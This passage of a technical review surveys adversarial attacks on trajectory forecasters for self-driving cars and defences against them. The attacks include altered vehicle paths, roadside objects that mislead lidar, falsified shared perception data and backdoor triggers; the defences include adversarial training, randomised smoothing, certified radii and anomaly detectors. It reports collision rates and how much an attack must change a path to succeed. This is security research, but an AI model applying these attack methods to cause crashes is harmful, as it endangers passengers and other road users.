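| Nothing | – | 0.115 | 0.5 |
| Past positions | ADE | 4.045 | 53.4 |
| Past positions, using Zhang and colleagues' search | ADE | 3.073 | 49.4 |
| Past acceleration and curvature | ADE | 1.030 | 1.7 |
| Past and future acceleration and curvature | ADE | 0.250 | 0.9 |
| Past and future acceleration and curvature | FDE | 0.581 | 1.1 |

The errors of 3 m and 4 m came from paths with an average acceleration of about 5 g, which no ordinary car can produce. Such accelerations were possible because the paths had ten positions per second. Zhang and colleagues' method also takes its limits from the data, and the simulator data included crashes with extreme accelerations, so the limits excluded very little. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge this. The older search can therefore fail badly on some data, but this result does not show that the paths on nuScenes were equally unrealistic.

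Once the motion was drivable, constraining the future as well reduced ADE from 1.030 m to 0.250 m. Sensible forecasts don't account for all of that difference, because the constraint also led the search to change the past path less. The largest shift in position fell from an average of 0.84 m to 0.15 m, and a smaller shift would normally cause a smaller error.

The error can exceed 0.250 m. When the search was set to raise FDE instead, ADE reached 0.581 m under the same constraints, about five times the normal error, so the search for the highest ADE had missed a more damaging path. This is still a modest distance, but errors grow with time, and this forecast covered only 1.2 seconds, compared with six on nuScenes.

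The stricter test doesn't fully remove the original problem either. The future path has to stay near the recorded route, but the car may travel along it earlier or later than in the recording, so the test would still count some error against a forecaster that correctly predicted the change in timing.

### A collision that the forecast misses

The researchers also tried to hide a coming collision from the forecaster. The attacker's car follows an almost normal path while the forecaster observes it, then drives into the ego vehicle. Altering the car's acceleration and curvature worked in about 72% of cases and moved its past positions by only 2 to 3 cm on average.

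Schumann and colleagues regard this as especially dangerous because the ego vehicle has at most 1.2 seconds to react. They are right about the danger, but this is weak evidence of a fault in the forecaster. The past path was practically unchanged, and the forecast was about as accurate as usual when measured against the recorded future. The driver then did something different. No forecaster can rule that out from 1.2 seconds of normal driving, although a good one might assign some probability to a path that leads to a collision.

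### The stricter attack on other data

Testing one forecaster in one kind of left turn is a narrow basis for judging how much vulnerability remains. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stricter attack with a second forecaster, ADAPT. They also added rounD, a dataset of drone recordings from German roundabouts, where the attacker's car tries to enter the roundabout in front of the ego vehicle. The table gives the ADE in metres without any defence.

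| Forecaster | Data | No attack | Changes up to 0.25 m | Up to 0.5 m | Up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Simulated left turns | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| ADAPT | Simulated left turns | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| Trajectron++ | Roundabouts | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| ADAPT | Roundabouts | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |

On the roundabouts, changes of up to 0.25 m multiplied the error of Trajectron++ by 43 but raised ADAPT's by only 22%. These attacks were designed to meet the reachable-future objection, so that objection does not explain the whole problem. The paper doesn't explain why the error of Trajectron++ rose so much. Its normal error was unusually low, so it may have learned fine details of the recorded motion that even a gentle change disturbs.

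On the left turns, however, ADAPT was less robust than Trajectron++. Its error was larger at every level of attack, and changes of up to 0.25 m increased it by 60%, compared with 40% for Trajectron++. A company could not judge its own forecaster from either set of results and would have to run the attack on its own model and data.

These are still white-box attacks on recorded or simulated paths. The software inserts the altered path directly, so the tests leave out the errors that cameras, lidar and tracking would add.

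### Bent roads and misplaced detections

An attacker can also change the forecaster's other inputs, such as the road layout or the van's detected position, without changing how the van drives.

The bent lanes that Pourkeshavarz and colleagues used come from *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2022). In that paper, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues bent the road in existing scenes, together with the vehicle's past path, and looked for shapes that made the forecaster predict a path off the road. The forecasters almost never did this on the original scenes, but the researchers could make them fail in more than 60% of scenes. They also found real roads with similar shapes.

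This test avoids part of the reachable-future problem, because a forecast that leaves the road is wrong unless the predicted car also leaves the road. But a driver cannot change the shape of a road, so the result mainly shows that a forecaster can fail in an unfamiliar town without an attacker. Somebody who could alter the self-driving car's stored map might exploit the same weakness.

In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead attacked the step that locates other vehicles. They placed objects at chosen spots near the road so that the lidar returns made the detection software misplace another car. The tracking software then passed the wrong position to the forecaster. As in the van example, one wrong position can be enough to change a vehicle's apparent speed or direction.

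The attacker therefore has to find a spot for the object that produces a harmful error, rather than drive a precise path. The ego vehicle's view of the object also changes as the vehicle approaches. Lou and colleagues first searched for position errors that would mislead the forecaster at a range of ego vehicle speeds, then looked for object locations that would cause those errors. On a public driving dataset, the attack led to collisions in up to 63% of cases. They also demonstrated it on a real test car.

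That demonstration addresses a gap in the other studies, which insert altered positions directly into the forecaster's input. Another vehicle could cause the same kind of input error by sending false positions by radio, if the ego vehicle relies on such messages.

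## Training and smoothing forecasters to resist altered inputs

Developers can make a forecaster less sensitive to small changes in a vehicle's path by training it on paths altered by attacks, or by averaging its forecasts over many slightly altered copies of the path it observes. Researchers at TU Delft published a test on German roundabouts in March 2026 in which averaging during both training and use cut Trajectron++'s average displacement error under attack from 4.99 m to 0.49 m. However, it tripled the error in normal traffic, and the same settings did not help a second forecaster against changes of the same size.

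### Training on attacked paths

Adversarial training attacks the forecaster while it is still learning. At each step, the software searches for a small change to a vehicle's past path that makes the current forecast as wrong as possible. It then adjusts the model to predict the recorded future anyway. If H is the past path, Δ the change, Y the recorded future, f the forecaster and θ its parameters, training looks for the θ that minimises

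average over all scenes of the largest error( f(H + Δ; θ), Y ) that any allowed Δ can cause.

These defences usually make forecasts less accurate in normal traffic. For example, a slight drift towards the lane marking is often an early sign of a lane change. An attacker can fake this drift, so adversarial training reduces its influence on the forecast, and the forecaster may then be slower to recognise real lane changes.

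In August 2022, Cao, Xu and colleagues presented a way to reduce this drawback in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*. The table shows the ADE, in metres, of the best of five candidate forecasts by AgentFormer on nuScenes. The clean column gives results for the models prepared for attacks of up to 0.5 m.

| Defence | Clean data | Changes up to 0.5 m | Changes up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
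| None | 1.86 | 5.09 | 8.57 |
| Smoothing the observed path | 2.40 | 4.43 | 7.44 |
| Smoothing the training paths | 2.11 | 4.19 | 6.79 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 | 6.81 |
| Cao and colleagues' version | 1.91 | 2.73 | 2.86 |

For changes of up to 0.5 m, the modified adversarial training reduced the error under attack by 46% and raised the error on clean data by 3%. Plain adversarial training reduced the error under attack by 25% and raised the error on clean data by 35%.

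Plain adversarial training did worse mainly because the attacks used in training were weak. AgentFormer produces its candidate forecasts from random draws, which makes it hard to calculate which change to the path does the most harm. Cao and colleagues replaced the random draw with its most likely value when searching for attacks. On a smaller version of AgentFormer, this step alone lowered the error under attack from 5.44 m to 3.88 m.

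The other additions mainly restored accuracy on clean data. Training also used unaltered paths and extra drivable paths, and it penalized the model when a small change to the input greatly changed its internal representation. Together, these additions cut the smaller model's error on clean data from 2.61 m to 2.14 m, close to the 2.05 m from ordinary training, but reduced its error under attack only to 3.69 m.

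The two smoothing defences in the table remove irregularities from a path. Zhang and colleagues proposed them in 2022 and reported that combining smoothing with training on altered data cut the error under attack by 28%.

The attacks in this comparison may involve motion that no driver could produce, because the stated limit restricts only how far each position moves. On nuScenes, shifting three successive positions by 1 m in alternating directions changes the apparent acceleration by 16 m/s², more than an ordinary car can achieve. Some of the error that the training removed may therefore come from paths nobody could drive.

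A forecaster trained against one attack may remain vulnerable to another. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this with LaneGCN on Argoverse in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*. An attack designed to raise the average displacement error pushed it to 5.17 m. Training on that same attack reduced the error to 3.76 m, while training on attacks that shift the forecast sideways reduced it only to 4.28 m. Training on attacks that shift the forecast forwards worked better than training on the matching attack, reducing the error to 3.33 m.

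The same study proposed a semantics-guided version, which also trains the model to recognise a vehicle's intended direction and how closely it follows the car in front. On average across models trained on different attacks, this version lowered the ADE under attack from 3.79 m with plain adversarial training to 3.51 m, but raised the clean error from 1.67 m to 1.75 m. Ordinary training had a clean error of 1.43 m.

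### Averaging forecasts over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can work with a finished forecaster. The software makes n copies of the observed path x, adds different random noise ε to each and averages the resulting forecasts:

g(x) = ( f(x + ε₁) + f(x + ε₂) + … + f(x + εₙ) ) / n.

The noise follows a normal distribution, and its standard deviation σ determines how far the copies differ from the observed path. This method has a similar name to Zhang and colleagues' smoothing but does almost the opposite, because it adds irregularities to the path.

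Suppose a forecaster predicts that a van will stay in its lane if its last position is less than 0.1 m off centre, and that it will move 3 m sideways if it is further off. An attacker who shifts the position from 0.05 m to 0.15 m changes the forecast by 3 m. Smoothing averages the forecasts for many copies of the input, each with random noise added. With noise of σ = 0.25 m, 42% of the copies are past 0.1 m before the shift and 58% after it, so the averaged forecast moves only from 1.26 m to 1.74 m.

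This method can also produce a wrong forecast when there is no attack. In the example, the averaged forecast puts the van between two lanes, where few drivers would stay.

Schumann and colleagues at TU Delft compared two places to add the noise. Shifting each position independently is simpler, but it produces impossible accelerations, as it does in attacks. At ten positions per second, noise of 0.25 m implies accelerations of around 60 m/s². Forecasters are not trained on such paths and may respond badly to them.

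The alternative is to add noise to the car's acceleration and steering and recalculate the path, which keeps the copies much closer to real driving. The researchers chose this noise to shift the positions by roughly as much as adding noise to them directly would. By their formula, for a path of 12 positions at ten per second, acceleration noise of only about 1 m/s² matches position noise of 0.25 m.

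### The best method depends on the forecaster

The next table shows the ADE in metres on the roundabouts. For each smoothed result, the researchers averaged the forecasts from 20 noisy copies of the input, with σ = 0.25 m. In some tests they added noise only when running the forecaster, and in others they also trained it on noisy paths.

| Forecaster | Noise added to | Noise in training | No attack | Changes up to 0.25 m | Changes up to 1 m |
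|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | nothing | – | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
| Trajectron++ | positions | no | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
| Trajectron++ | positions | yes | 0.300 | 1.171 | 1.724 |
| Trajectron++ | acceleration and steering | no | 0.533 | 2.822 | 4.880 |
| Trajectron++ | acceleration and steering | yes | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 |
| ADAPT | nothing | – | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 |
| ADAPT | positions | no | 1.504 | 1.582 | 1.644 |
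| ADAPT | positions | yes | 1.174 | 1.185 | 1.206 |
| ADAPT | acceleration and steering | no | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.569 |
| ADAPT | acceleration and steering | yes | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.685 |

The attack barely affected ADAPT, unlike Trajectron++, so smoothing could not help ADAPT much. Position noise harmed ADAPT far more than the attack did. ADAPT did best with noise on acceleration and steering and no extra training. Trajectron++ needed the extra training to benefit fully from acceleration and steering noise, and did better with position noise without it.

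Adding too much noise can make forecasts less accurate than adding none. When the researchers raised the noise level σ to 1 m on acceleration and steering without retraining Trajectron++, its error under the smallest attack rose to 10.6 m, about twice the error with no defence.

Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing reduces accuracy on clean data at most marginally, but elsewhere they acknowledge an exception, Trajectron++ on the roundabouts. The best protection for that model there added 0.26 m to its error on clean data and removed 4.5 m from its error under attack. Smoothing would therefore lower the average error only if more than about 5% of scenes were under attack. The better argument for it is that a 5 m error can be dangerous, while a 0.38 m error usually isn't.

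On simulated left turns, position noise lowered Trajectron++'s error under attack by only 1% to 4%. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs, so this may not be a real improvement. On the same turns, noise on acceleration and steering helped ADAPT much more. Its error under changes of up to 1 m fell from 2.95 m to 1.43 m, and its error on unaltered inputs stayed the same.

### Did the attacks target the smoothed forecaster?

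The paper does not state whether the researchers designed new attacks against each smoothed forecaster or reused those designed against the original. Results from reused attacks would be weaker evidence that smoothing works, because a path that exploits one weak spot may fail once noise moves it slightly, even if another path would mislead the smoothed forecaster just as badly.

Some results suggest that the attacks were not well matched to the smoothed models. ADAPT with noise on acceleration and steering had an error of 1.51 m on the left turns when the attacker could change the path by up to 0.25 m, but only 1.43 m when the limit was 1 m. An attacker with the larger limit could have used the smaller change, so a perfect search would have caused at least as much error. This isn't proof, because searches are imperfect and the noise is random.

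A stronger test would let the attacker adapt to the defence. At each step of the search, the attacker would choose changes that raise the average error over many noisy copies of the input. With 20 copies, each step would take about 20 times as much computation, which is practical for an attack prepared in advance. Cao and colleagues argued in 2022 that older smoothing defences become less effective against adaptive attacks. Adversarial training already includes some adaptation, because each training step generates attacks against the current version of the model.

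A real attacker might not know which defence a car uses. The review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) criticises the field for focusing on white-box attacks when most driving systems are black boxes to outsiders. But a defence that relies on secrecy stops protecting the car once attackers learn how it works.

### What a certified radius guarantees

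Certification calculates a limit, called the certified radius, within which no change to the input can defeat the smoothed forecaster. The method defines what counts as defeat, and researchers don't have to choose which attacks to test. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, June 2026) applied certification to pedestrian forecasts.

Their software makes many noisy copies of a recorded scene and runs the forecaster on each. It counts a copy as safe if the forecast stays within a chosen distance s of the path the pedestrian actually took. Let p be the lowest share of safe copies that is consistent with this count at a confidence level of 99.9%. If p is more than one half, the certified radius is

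R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p of the distribution below it. For σ = 0.3 m, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.38 m, and 99% gives 0.70 m. Any change to the input with a total size of at most R leaves at least half of the noisy copies safe, however the attacker chose it.

The total size of the shifts is the square root of the sum of their squares, over every position of every pedestrian in the scene. A radius of 0.73 m therefore covers a shift of 0.73 m in one position, or of 0.26 m in each of the eight past positions of a single pedestrian.

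One test required every candidate forecast to be safe, apart from a small allowed error rate. For one pedestrian's path and s = 2 m, Trajectron++ had a certified radius of 0.73 m, the largest the method could certify with the noise and number of copies used. AgentFormer could be certified only after the researchers relaxed s to 3 m. In a broader test on 500 scenes per dataset, a copy counted as safe if at least one of its 20 candidates was close enough, so this certificate shares minADE's weakness of ignoring the other 19.

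The choice of s matters because a forecast that is wrong by an average of 2 m still counts as safe. The original forecasters had a best-of-20 ADE of 0.2 to 0.3 m on these data. A 2 m error can be the difference between a pedestrian standing on the kerb and walking in front of the car.

The guarantee also allows up to half of the noisy copies to be unsafe, and it does not directly cover the single path that the software selects from them. A car cannot calculate the radius while driving, because the calculation needs the path the pedestrian actually takes, so developers can use the radius only to compare forecasters on recorded scenes.

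The guarantee covers only changes to past positions. Zheng (2023) raised forecasting errors on nuScenes by 29% to 110% by altering the map (*Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map Based Attacks*). Schumann and colleagues left open whether such guarantees would be tight enough to be useful for vehicles.

### Detecting an altered path

A detector tries to recognise an altered path so that the car can treat the forecast with caution. *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories* (Jiao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposed two kinds. One trains on both normal and attacked scenes. It reduces each scene to 32 numbers, chosen so that normal scenes resemble one another and differ from attacked ones, and a classifier then uses those numbers to tell the two apart.

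The second kind of detector is trained only on normal driving, which is useful when nobody knows what the attack will look like. It compresses a scene to ten numbers, including the vehicle's intended direction and the time gap to the car in front, and rebuilds the past path from them. If the rebuilt path differs too much from the observed one, it raises an alarm. The researchers report that both kinds clearly outperformed earlier detectors on Argoverse and Argoverse 2.

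Even a small rate of false alarms would be a problem. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of normal paths, a car that checked 20 vehicles once per second would raise 72 false alarms an hour. Many would probably come from unusual but genuine driving, such as a swerve around a pothole, when the car most needs a good forecast.

After detecting a suspicious path, the car still has to respond to it. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues proposed smoothing the path. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, detection and smoothing together lowered AgentFormer's error by only 13%, from 5.09 m to 4.45 m, when inputs were altered by up to 0.5 m.

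Attackers can make their paths harder to detect. According to *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (2024), anomaly detectors can easily identify earlier attacks because their paths differ so much from human driving, so the paper aims for a stealthier attack. Fan, Wang and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Attack on Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles with Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained one network to produce attack paths and another to tell them from real driving, so that the paths became more realistic.

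Fan, Wang and Li also published an unsupervised detector for adversarial trajectories in 2024 that does not need labelled attacks for training. Schumann and colleagues describe it as a possible way to keep a hostile driver from misleading a car. Their own attack would be a demanding test for the detector because it imitates the normal driving that such a detector accepts.

### Why a learned backdoor can survive

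All these methods assume that nobody has tampered with the training data and that the attacker makes a small change to what the forecaster observes. A backdoor violates the first assumption and often the second. In Messaoud and colleagues' attack, for example, a trigger car that braked at 3 m/s² for 1.5 seconds would end up about 3.4 m behind where it would otherwise have been, so a search limited to changes of 1 m would not find this trigger.

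Adversarial training could strengthen such a backdoor. The recorded future in a poisoned scene is the attacker's false path, so the forecaster learns to predict that path even when the trigger is slightly different. This would help an attacker who can't drive the trigger manoeuvre exactly.

Randomised smoothing fails if the trigger is still recognisable in most of the noisy copies, because the software then averages many forecasts that are wrong in the same way. A certified radius for clean scenes does not cover a trigger that changes the scene by more than that radius. If the test recordings are poisoned too, the calculation counts the false path as correct. A detector trained on the same data may also learn to treat the trigger as normal.

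Adversarial training might incidentally weaken one kind of backdoor. The trigger that Pourkeshavarz and colleagues computed is a small shift in the target vehicle's past path, much like the changes used in adversarial training. If most training scenes are clean, the forecaster might learn to ignore the trigger, but nobody appears to have tested this as of October 2026.

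## How a wrong forecast changes the driving plan

Researchers have measured most of the attacks and defences described so far in metres of forecast error, which is a poor guide to what the car will do. A forecast can be wrong by several metres without changing how the ego vehicle drives, but a much smaller error can cause a crash if it makes the planner brake a second too late.

A few studies test how an attack affects the self-driving car's driving. In simulations of *AdvDO*, the 2022 attack that alters a car's acceleration and steering, the self-driving car collided in 17% of scenes when a simple planner made one six-second plan. The rate was 8% when the planner made a new plan every half second. In a study from May 2026, shifting another vehicle's reported position by up to half a metre made the self-driving car brake on a clear road in 9 of 12 simulated runs.

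### How a planner uses forecasts

A typical planner considers a set of candidate paths, such as keeping the current speed, braking gently or moving to the right, and calculates a cost for each. In simplified form,

cost = a · (collision risk) + b · (lost progress) + c · (discomfort),

where a, b and c set how much each part matters. The planner chooses the path with the lowest cost, and the car starts to follow it. A fraction of a second later, the planner repeats the calculation with new forecasts. The forecasts affect the collision risk, which depends on where other vehicles will be when the ego vehicle reaches each point on its path.

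Suppose the forecaster gives the van in the left lane a 5% chance of cutting in, which would cause a collision if the car kept its current speed. The planner assigns a penalty of 100 to a collision and 3 to braking. Keeping speed then has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is more than the penalty for braking, so the planner brakes. If an attack lowers the forecast chance of a cut-in to 2%, the expected penalty falls to 2 and the planner keeps the car's speed.

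Only the probabilities have changed, so neither the ADE of the most probable forecast nor the minADE would reveal the attack. An attacker could also raise the probability of a cut-in from 2% to 5%, which would make the car brake for a van that is going straight.

Planners differ in how they treat this uncertainty. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested two planners. RVO treats the forecast motion as certain and chooses a speed that avoids a collision over a short period. DESPOT accounts for several possible outcomes and for how other road users respond to the ego vehicle. If a planner like RVO received only the most probable forecast, it would ignore the 5% possibility, so an attacker would have to change the most probable forecast to affect the plan.

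### Braking one second too late

A wrong forecast can hide a real hazard. Suppose the ego vehicle follows 12 m behind another car, both travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and both can brake at 6 m/s². The car in front brakes to a stop, which takes 2.5 seconds and 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m. If the ego vehicle brakes at the same moment, it stops in the same distance, still 12 m behind.

Now suppose the forecaster predicts that the car in front will keep its speed, so the planner starts braking one second late. During that second, the car in front slows to 9 m/s and the gap shrinks by 3 m to 9 m. Once both cars are braking equally hard, the ego vehicle remains 6 m/s faster, so it closes the gap in 1.5 seconds. It hits the car in front at 6 m/s (about 22 km/h), just as that car comes to a halt 2.5 seconds after it began braking.

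| Delay before the ego vehicle brakes | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 s | stops 12 m behind |
| 0.5 s | stops 4.5 m behind |
| 0.8 s | stops just as it touches the other car |
| 0.9 s | hits it at 4.2 m/s |
| 1 s | hits it at 6 m/s |
| 1.5 s | hits it at 9 m/s, while both cars are still moving |

The duration of a forecast error matters as much as its size, because the result changes quickly once the delay passes 0.8 seconds. During a one-second delay, a planner that receives two forecasts per second would act on two bad forecasts, while one that receives ten per second would act on ten.

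### Braking for nothing

A wrong forecast can also predict a hazard that doesn't exist, such as a van cutting in. If the ego vehicle brakes hard in response, the vehicle behind may hit it. Suppose a driver follows 12 m behind at the same speed and takes one second to react. The numbers are the same as in the previous example, but the ego vehicle is now in front, so the driver hits it at 6 m/s.

This assumes that the ego vehicle brakes to a stop. If the next forecast is correct and the braking ends after half a second, the ego vehicle slows by only 3 m/s. The gap is still 9.75 m when the driver behind reacts, and the passengers feel only an unpleasant jolt.

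The planner may also steer away from the false hazard, perhaps into another lane or off the road. Steering is harder to undo than braking because the car may already be beside another vehicle by the time the forecast is correct again.

### What gives the car time to recover

Replanning helps if the later forecasts are better. When the car in front slows down, its new positions are evidence against a forecast that it would keep its speed, and the planner can still brake. An attacker must therefore keep the forecast wrong as new positions arrive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found in 2022 that this is harder than misleading a single forecast.

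A longer following distance gives the planner more time to detect the mistake. If both cars start at speed v and can brake equally hard, a delay of τ seconds reduces the final gap by v·τ. At 15 m/s, the ego vehicle needs a gap of at least 15 m to tolerate a one-second delay and 30 m to tolerate a two-second delay. But a planner that always leaves long gaps makes slower progress and gives other drivers more room to cut in.

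A car can also have a separate emergency braking system that follows a fixed rule. For example, the system might divide the measured distance to the car in front by the closing speed, which gives the time to collision if neither car changes speed, and brake when that time falls below a threshold. It doesn't use a learned forecast, so an attack that changes only the forecast doesn't affect it.

In the braking example, a threshold of three seconds would start the brakes after 0.61 seconds, and the ego vehicle would stop about 2.9 m behind the vehicle ahead. A threshold of two seconds would start them after 0.83 seconds, slightly too late to avoid a collision, but the impact speed would be only about 2.3 m/s. These figures assume that the brakes reach full force instantly. A higher threshold would prevent more crashes but also cause more needless braking, for example behind a car that is slowing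 to turn off the road.

An emergency brake also cannot cancel needless braking, and if it uses a simple rule that checks only the lane ahead, it will not react to the van until the van starts to enter that lane. Lou, Zhu and colleagues used roadside objects to mislead a lidar. An attack like this, which falsifies a vehicle's measured position, could mislead the emergency brake as well as the forecaster.

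### Why accuracy on recordings says little about driving

In a recorded dataset, the ego vehicle follows its original path whatever the forecaster predicts. On the road, the forecast changes how the ego vehicle drives, which changes how other people drive. If the ego vehicle brakes because it expects a van to cut in, the van's driver may move into the larger gap. The braking has then made the forecast come true. In a recording where the ego vehicle kept its speed and the van stayed in its lane, the same forecast would count as an error.

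Tran and colleagues call this difference the dynamics gap and measured it in SUMMIT, a simulator with real street maps. Its vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians react to the ego vehicle. They trained forecasters on scenarios recorded in the simulator and calculated each one's ADE on recorded data. They connected eight of the forecasters to the RVO and DESPOT planners and simulated 50 journeys per forecaster in each experiment. The driving score combined safety, average speed and smoothness. Since DESPOT rarely caused a collision, the researchers counted any approach closer than 1 m as unsafe.

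Average displacement error (ADE) on recorded data had no significant correlation with the driving score. With the DESPOT planner, cars using less accurate forecasters appeared to drive better, but the researchers reject this result as implausible and statistically unsupported. When they instead measured ADE during the simulated journeys, lower error correlated with better driving for both planners.

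By one estimate, the dynamics gap explains 77.0% of the mismatch between accuracy on recorded data and driving performance with the RVO planner, and 70.3% with the DESPOT planner. With RVO, allowing for several candidate forecasts instead of one also explains 70%, so the two effects must overlap and the percentages are not shares of a whole. The comparison includes only eight forecasters, so one unusual model could change it considerably.

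The time a forecaster takes to run also affected the driving. The next table shows driving scores with DESPOT (higher is better). In the third column the simulation runs at real speed, and in the last it runs 30 times slower, which gives the planner more time for each decision.

| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Score at real speed | Score at 1/30 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
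| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM, a basic neural network | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.692 |

Constant velocity, the crudest forecasting method, produced the best driving in real time. The DESPOT planner uses many forecasts for each decision, so a slow forecaster leaves it too little time to find a good plan. When the planner had more time, the LSTM produced better driving than constant velocity.

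Randomised smoothing, one of the defences in the previous section, would take LaneGCN almost half a second with 20 noisy copies if the computer processed them one after another. Processing them together on a graphics card could be much faster, but a company would still have to check that the benefit of the defence outweighs the harm from the delay.

Da and colleagues tested the link between accuracy and driving again in December 2025, on 9,059 scenarios from nuScenes. They connected three learned forecasters, MTR, Autobot and Wayformer, to a planner that generates smooth paths relative to the lane. Larger forecasting errors went with slightly better driving scores. The correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.42 across the three forecasters and six error measures.

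Speed may explain the result, since bad forecasts probably do not improve driving. In fast traffic, forecasts miss by more metres, but the ego vehicle also finishes its journey sooner, which raises its efficiency score. The separate results support this explanation. Forecast error had a correlation of 0.24 to 0.31 with efficiency. Its correlation with collisions was at most 0.12, in either direction, so it barely predicted whether the car would crash.

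The researchers propose a different score, which uses a small network to estimate how critical a scene is. The score mainly rewards a wide spread of candidate futures in critical scenes and accuracy in simple ones. It correlated positively with driving performance for all three forecasters, but only at 0.18 to 0.27. Its correlation with collisions never exceeded 0.16 in magnitude, so it explained less than 3% of their variation.

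Such a score could also be a poor test for tampering. It improves as the candidate paths spread out, whether or not they are plausible, so a backdoor that added a false path to the forecast could improve the score in the most critical scenes.

Neither study included an attacker, so their results do not show that errors caused by an attack are harmless. Ordinary errors point in many directions and often involve vehicles that do not affect the plan. An attacker can choose a nearby vehicle and push its forecast into the ego vehicle's path, so an extra metre of error from an attack may be far more dangerous than an extra metre of ordinary error.

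### Collisions with and without replanning

The *AdvDO* experiments, which attacked AgentFormer and Trajectron++ on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, show how much of the added error affects the plan. The researchers calculated the ordinary ADE and a planning-aware version, which gives more weight to a forecast if a small change in it would strongly affect the cost of the ego vehicle's plan. The table shows both in metres, with the percentage rises calculated from them.

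| Forecaster | ADE before and under attack | Rise | Planning-aware ADE before and under attack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 → 3.39 | 85% | 1.38 → 2.05 | 49% |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 → 3.81 | 73% | 1.46 → 2.24 | 53% |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 → 3.20 | 70% | 1.42 → 2.11 | 49% |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 → 3.58 | 70% | 1.76 → 2.46 | 40% |

The paper's summary gives lower figures, a rise of more than 50% in general error and 37% in planning-aware error, possibly because it also covers other measures. In both sets of figures, planning-aware error rose less, so some of the added error was in forecasts that mattered little to the ego vehicle. This is unsurprising, because the attack was designed to maximise general error, not the effect on the plan.

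The researchers then connected the forecasts to two planners. The rule-based planner keeps the ego vehicle in the middle of its lane. The other planner can choose from a wider range of paths. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly calculates the best controls for the next few seconds. In one test, the ego vehicle followed a six-second plan to the end. In the second test, it replanned every half second, and the attacker tried to distort six forecasts in a row.

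| Outcome under attack | One six-second plan | New plan every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner: collisions | 26 of 150 (17%) | 12 of 150 (8%) |
| MPC planner: collisions | 10 of 150 (7%) | 7 of 150 (5%) |
| MPC planner: left the road | 43 of 150 (29%) | 23 of 150 (15%) |

Replanning roughly halved the rule-based planner's collisions and the MPC planner's road departures, even though the attack continued over several forecasts. It helped less with the MPC planner's collisions, which were already rare.

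The two planners also failed differently. The rule-based planner always stayed in its lane, so it never left the road but couldn't dodge an oncoming car. The MPC planner could move sideways to avoid a collision, but it sometimes drove off the road. A company that chose a planner on collision rate alone would overlook the off-road driving.

The paper doesn't report how the same planners performed when not under attack, so it is unclear how many of these failures the attack caused. The MPC planner was a simple one that the researchers built themselves, and it might have left the road in some scenes even without an attack.

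The other vehicles also followed their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle did, even in the second test, which the researchers call closed-loop because the ego vehicle replans. In one of their examples, the attack makes the ego vehicle stop, and a car drives into it from behind. A real driver might have braked in time, so the number of such collisions in the test is probably too high. The attacker also had white-box access and knew the recorded future of every vehicle, which nobody on a road could know.

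### From half a metre to a hard brake

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) simulates traffic that responds to the self-driving car's decisions. The attacker falsifies data that vehicles send each other, rather than driving a car along a misleading path as in the 2022 attack.

The study concerns collaborative perception, in which cars share processed sensor data so that each can detect objects it can't see itself. The attacker controls one of these cars and alters the data it sends, so that the ego vehicle perceives a third vehicle slightly away from its true position. Digital signatures would not expose the attack, because the attacking car has a valid identity.

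Each false position is at most 0.5 m from the true one, and the attack lasts for three frames, a tenth of a second apart. According to the researchers, these shifts add up to a tracking error of about 1.4 m, which leads to an average forecast error of about 3 to 5 m.

A small error in a vehicle's measured position can cause a large forecast error, partly because the interval between frames is short. A sideways shift of 0.5 m in a tenth of a second looks like a speed of 5 m/s. The tracking software smooths its measurements, which would reduce this apparent speed. But even if it kept only 30%, the vehicle would appear to move sideways at 1.5 m/s, and a forecaster that continued this motion would put it 3 m to the side after two seconds, which is most of a lane.

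The researchers first tested the attack on recorded scenarios, trying to make another vehicle appear to move towards the self-driving car. They counted a scenario as dangerous if the forecast brought the two within 3 m of each other, which they assumed would trigger emergency braking. This happened in 19% to 50% of simulated scenarios, depending on the perception model and on what the attacker knew about the forecaster, but in only 7% to 11% of scenarios recorded in real traffic. The "up to 50%" in the paper's abstract refers to the simulated data.

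The attacker did not need to know which forecaster the ego vehicle used. Attacks designed against GRIP++ also misled Trajectron++, and on the simulated recordings they produced dangerous forecasts in 38% to 50% of cases. The researchers think the attacks transfer because they mainly corrupt the tracking, and any forecaster that receives the false track will continue it.

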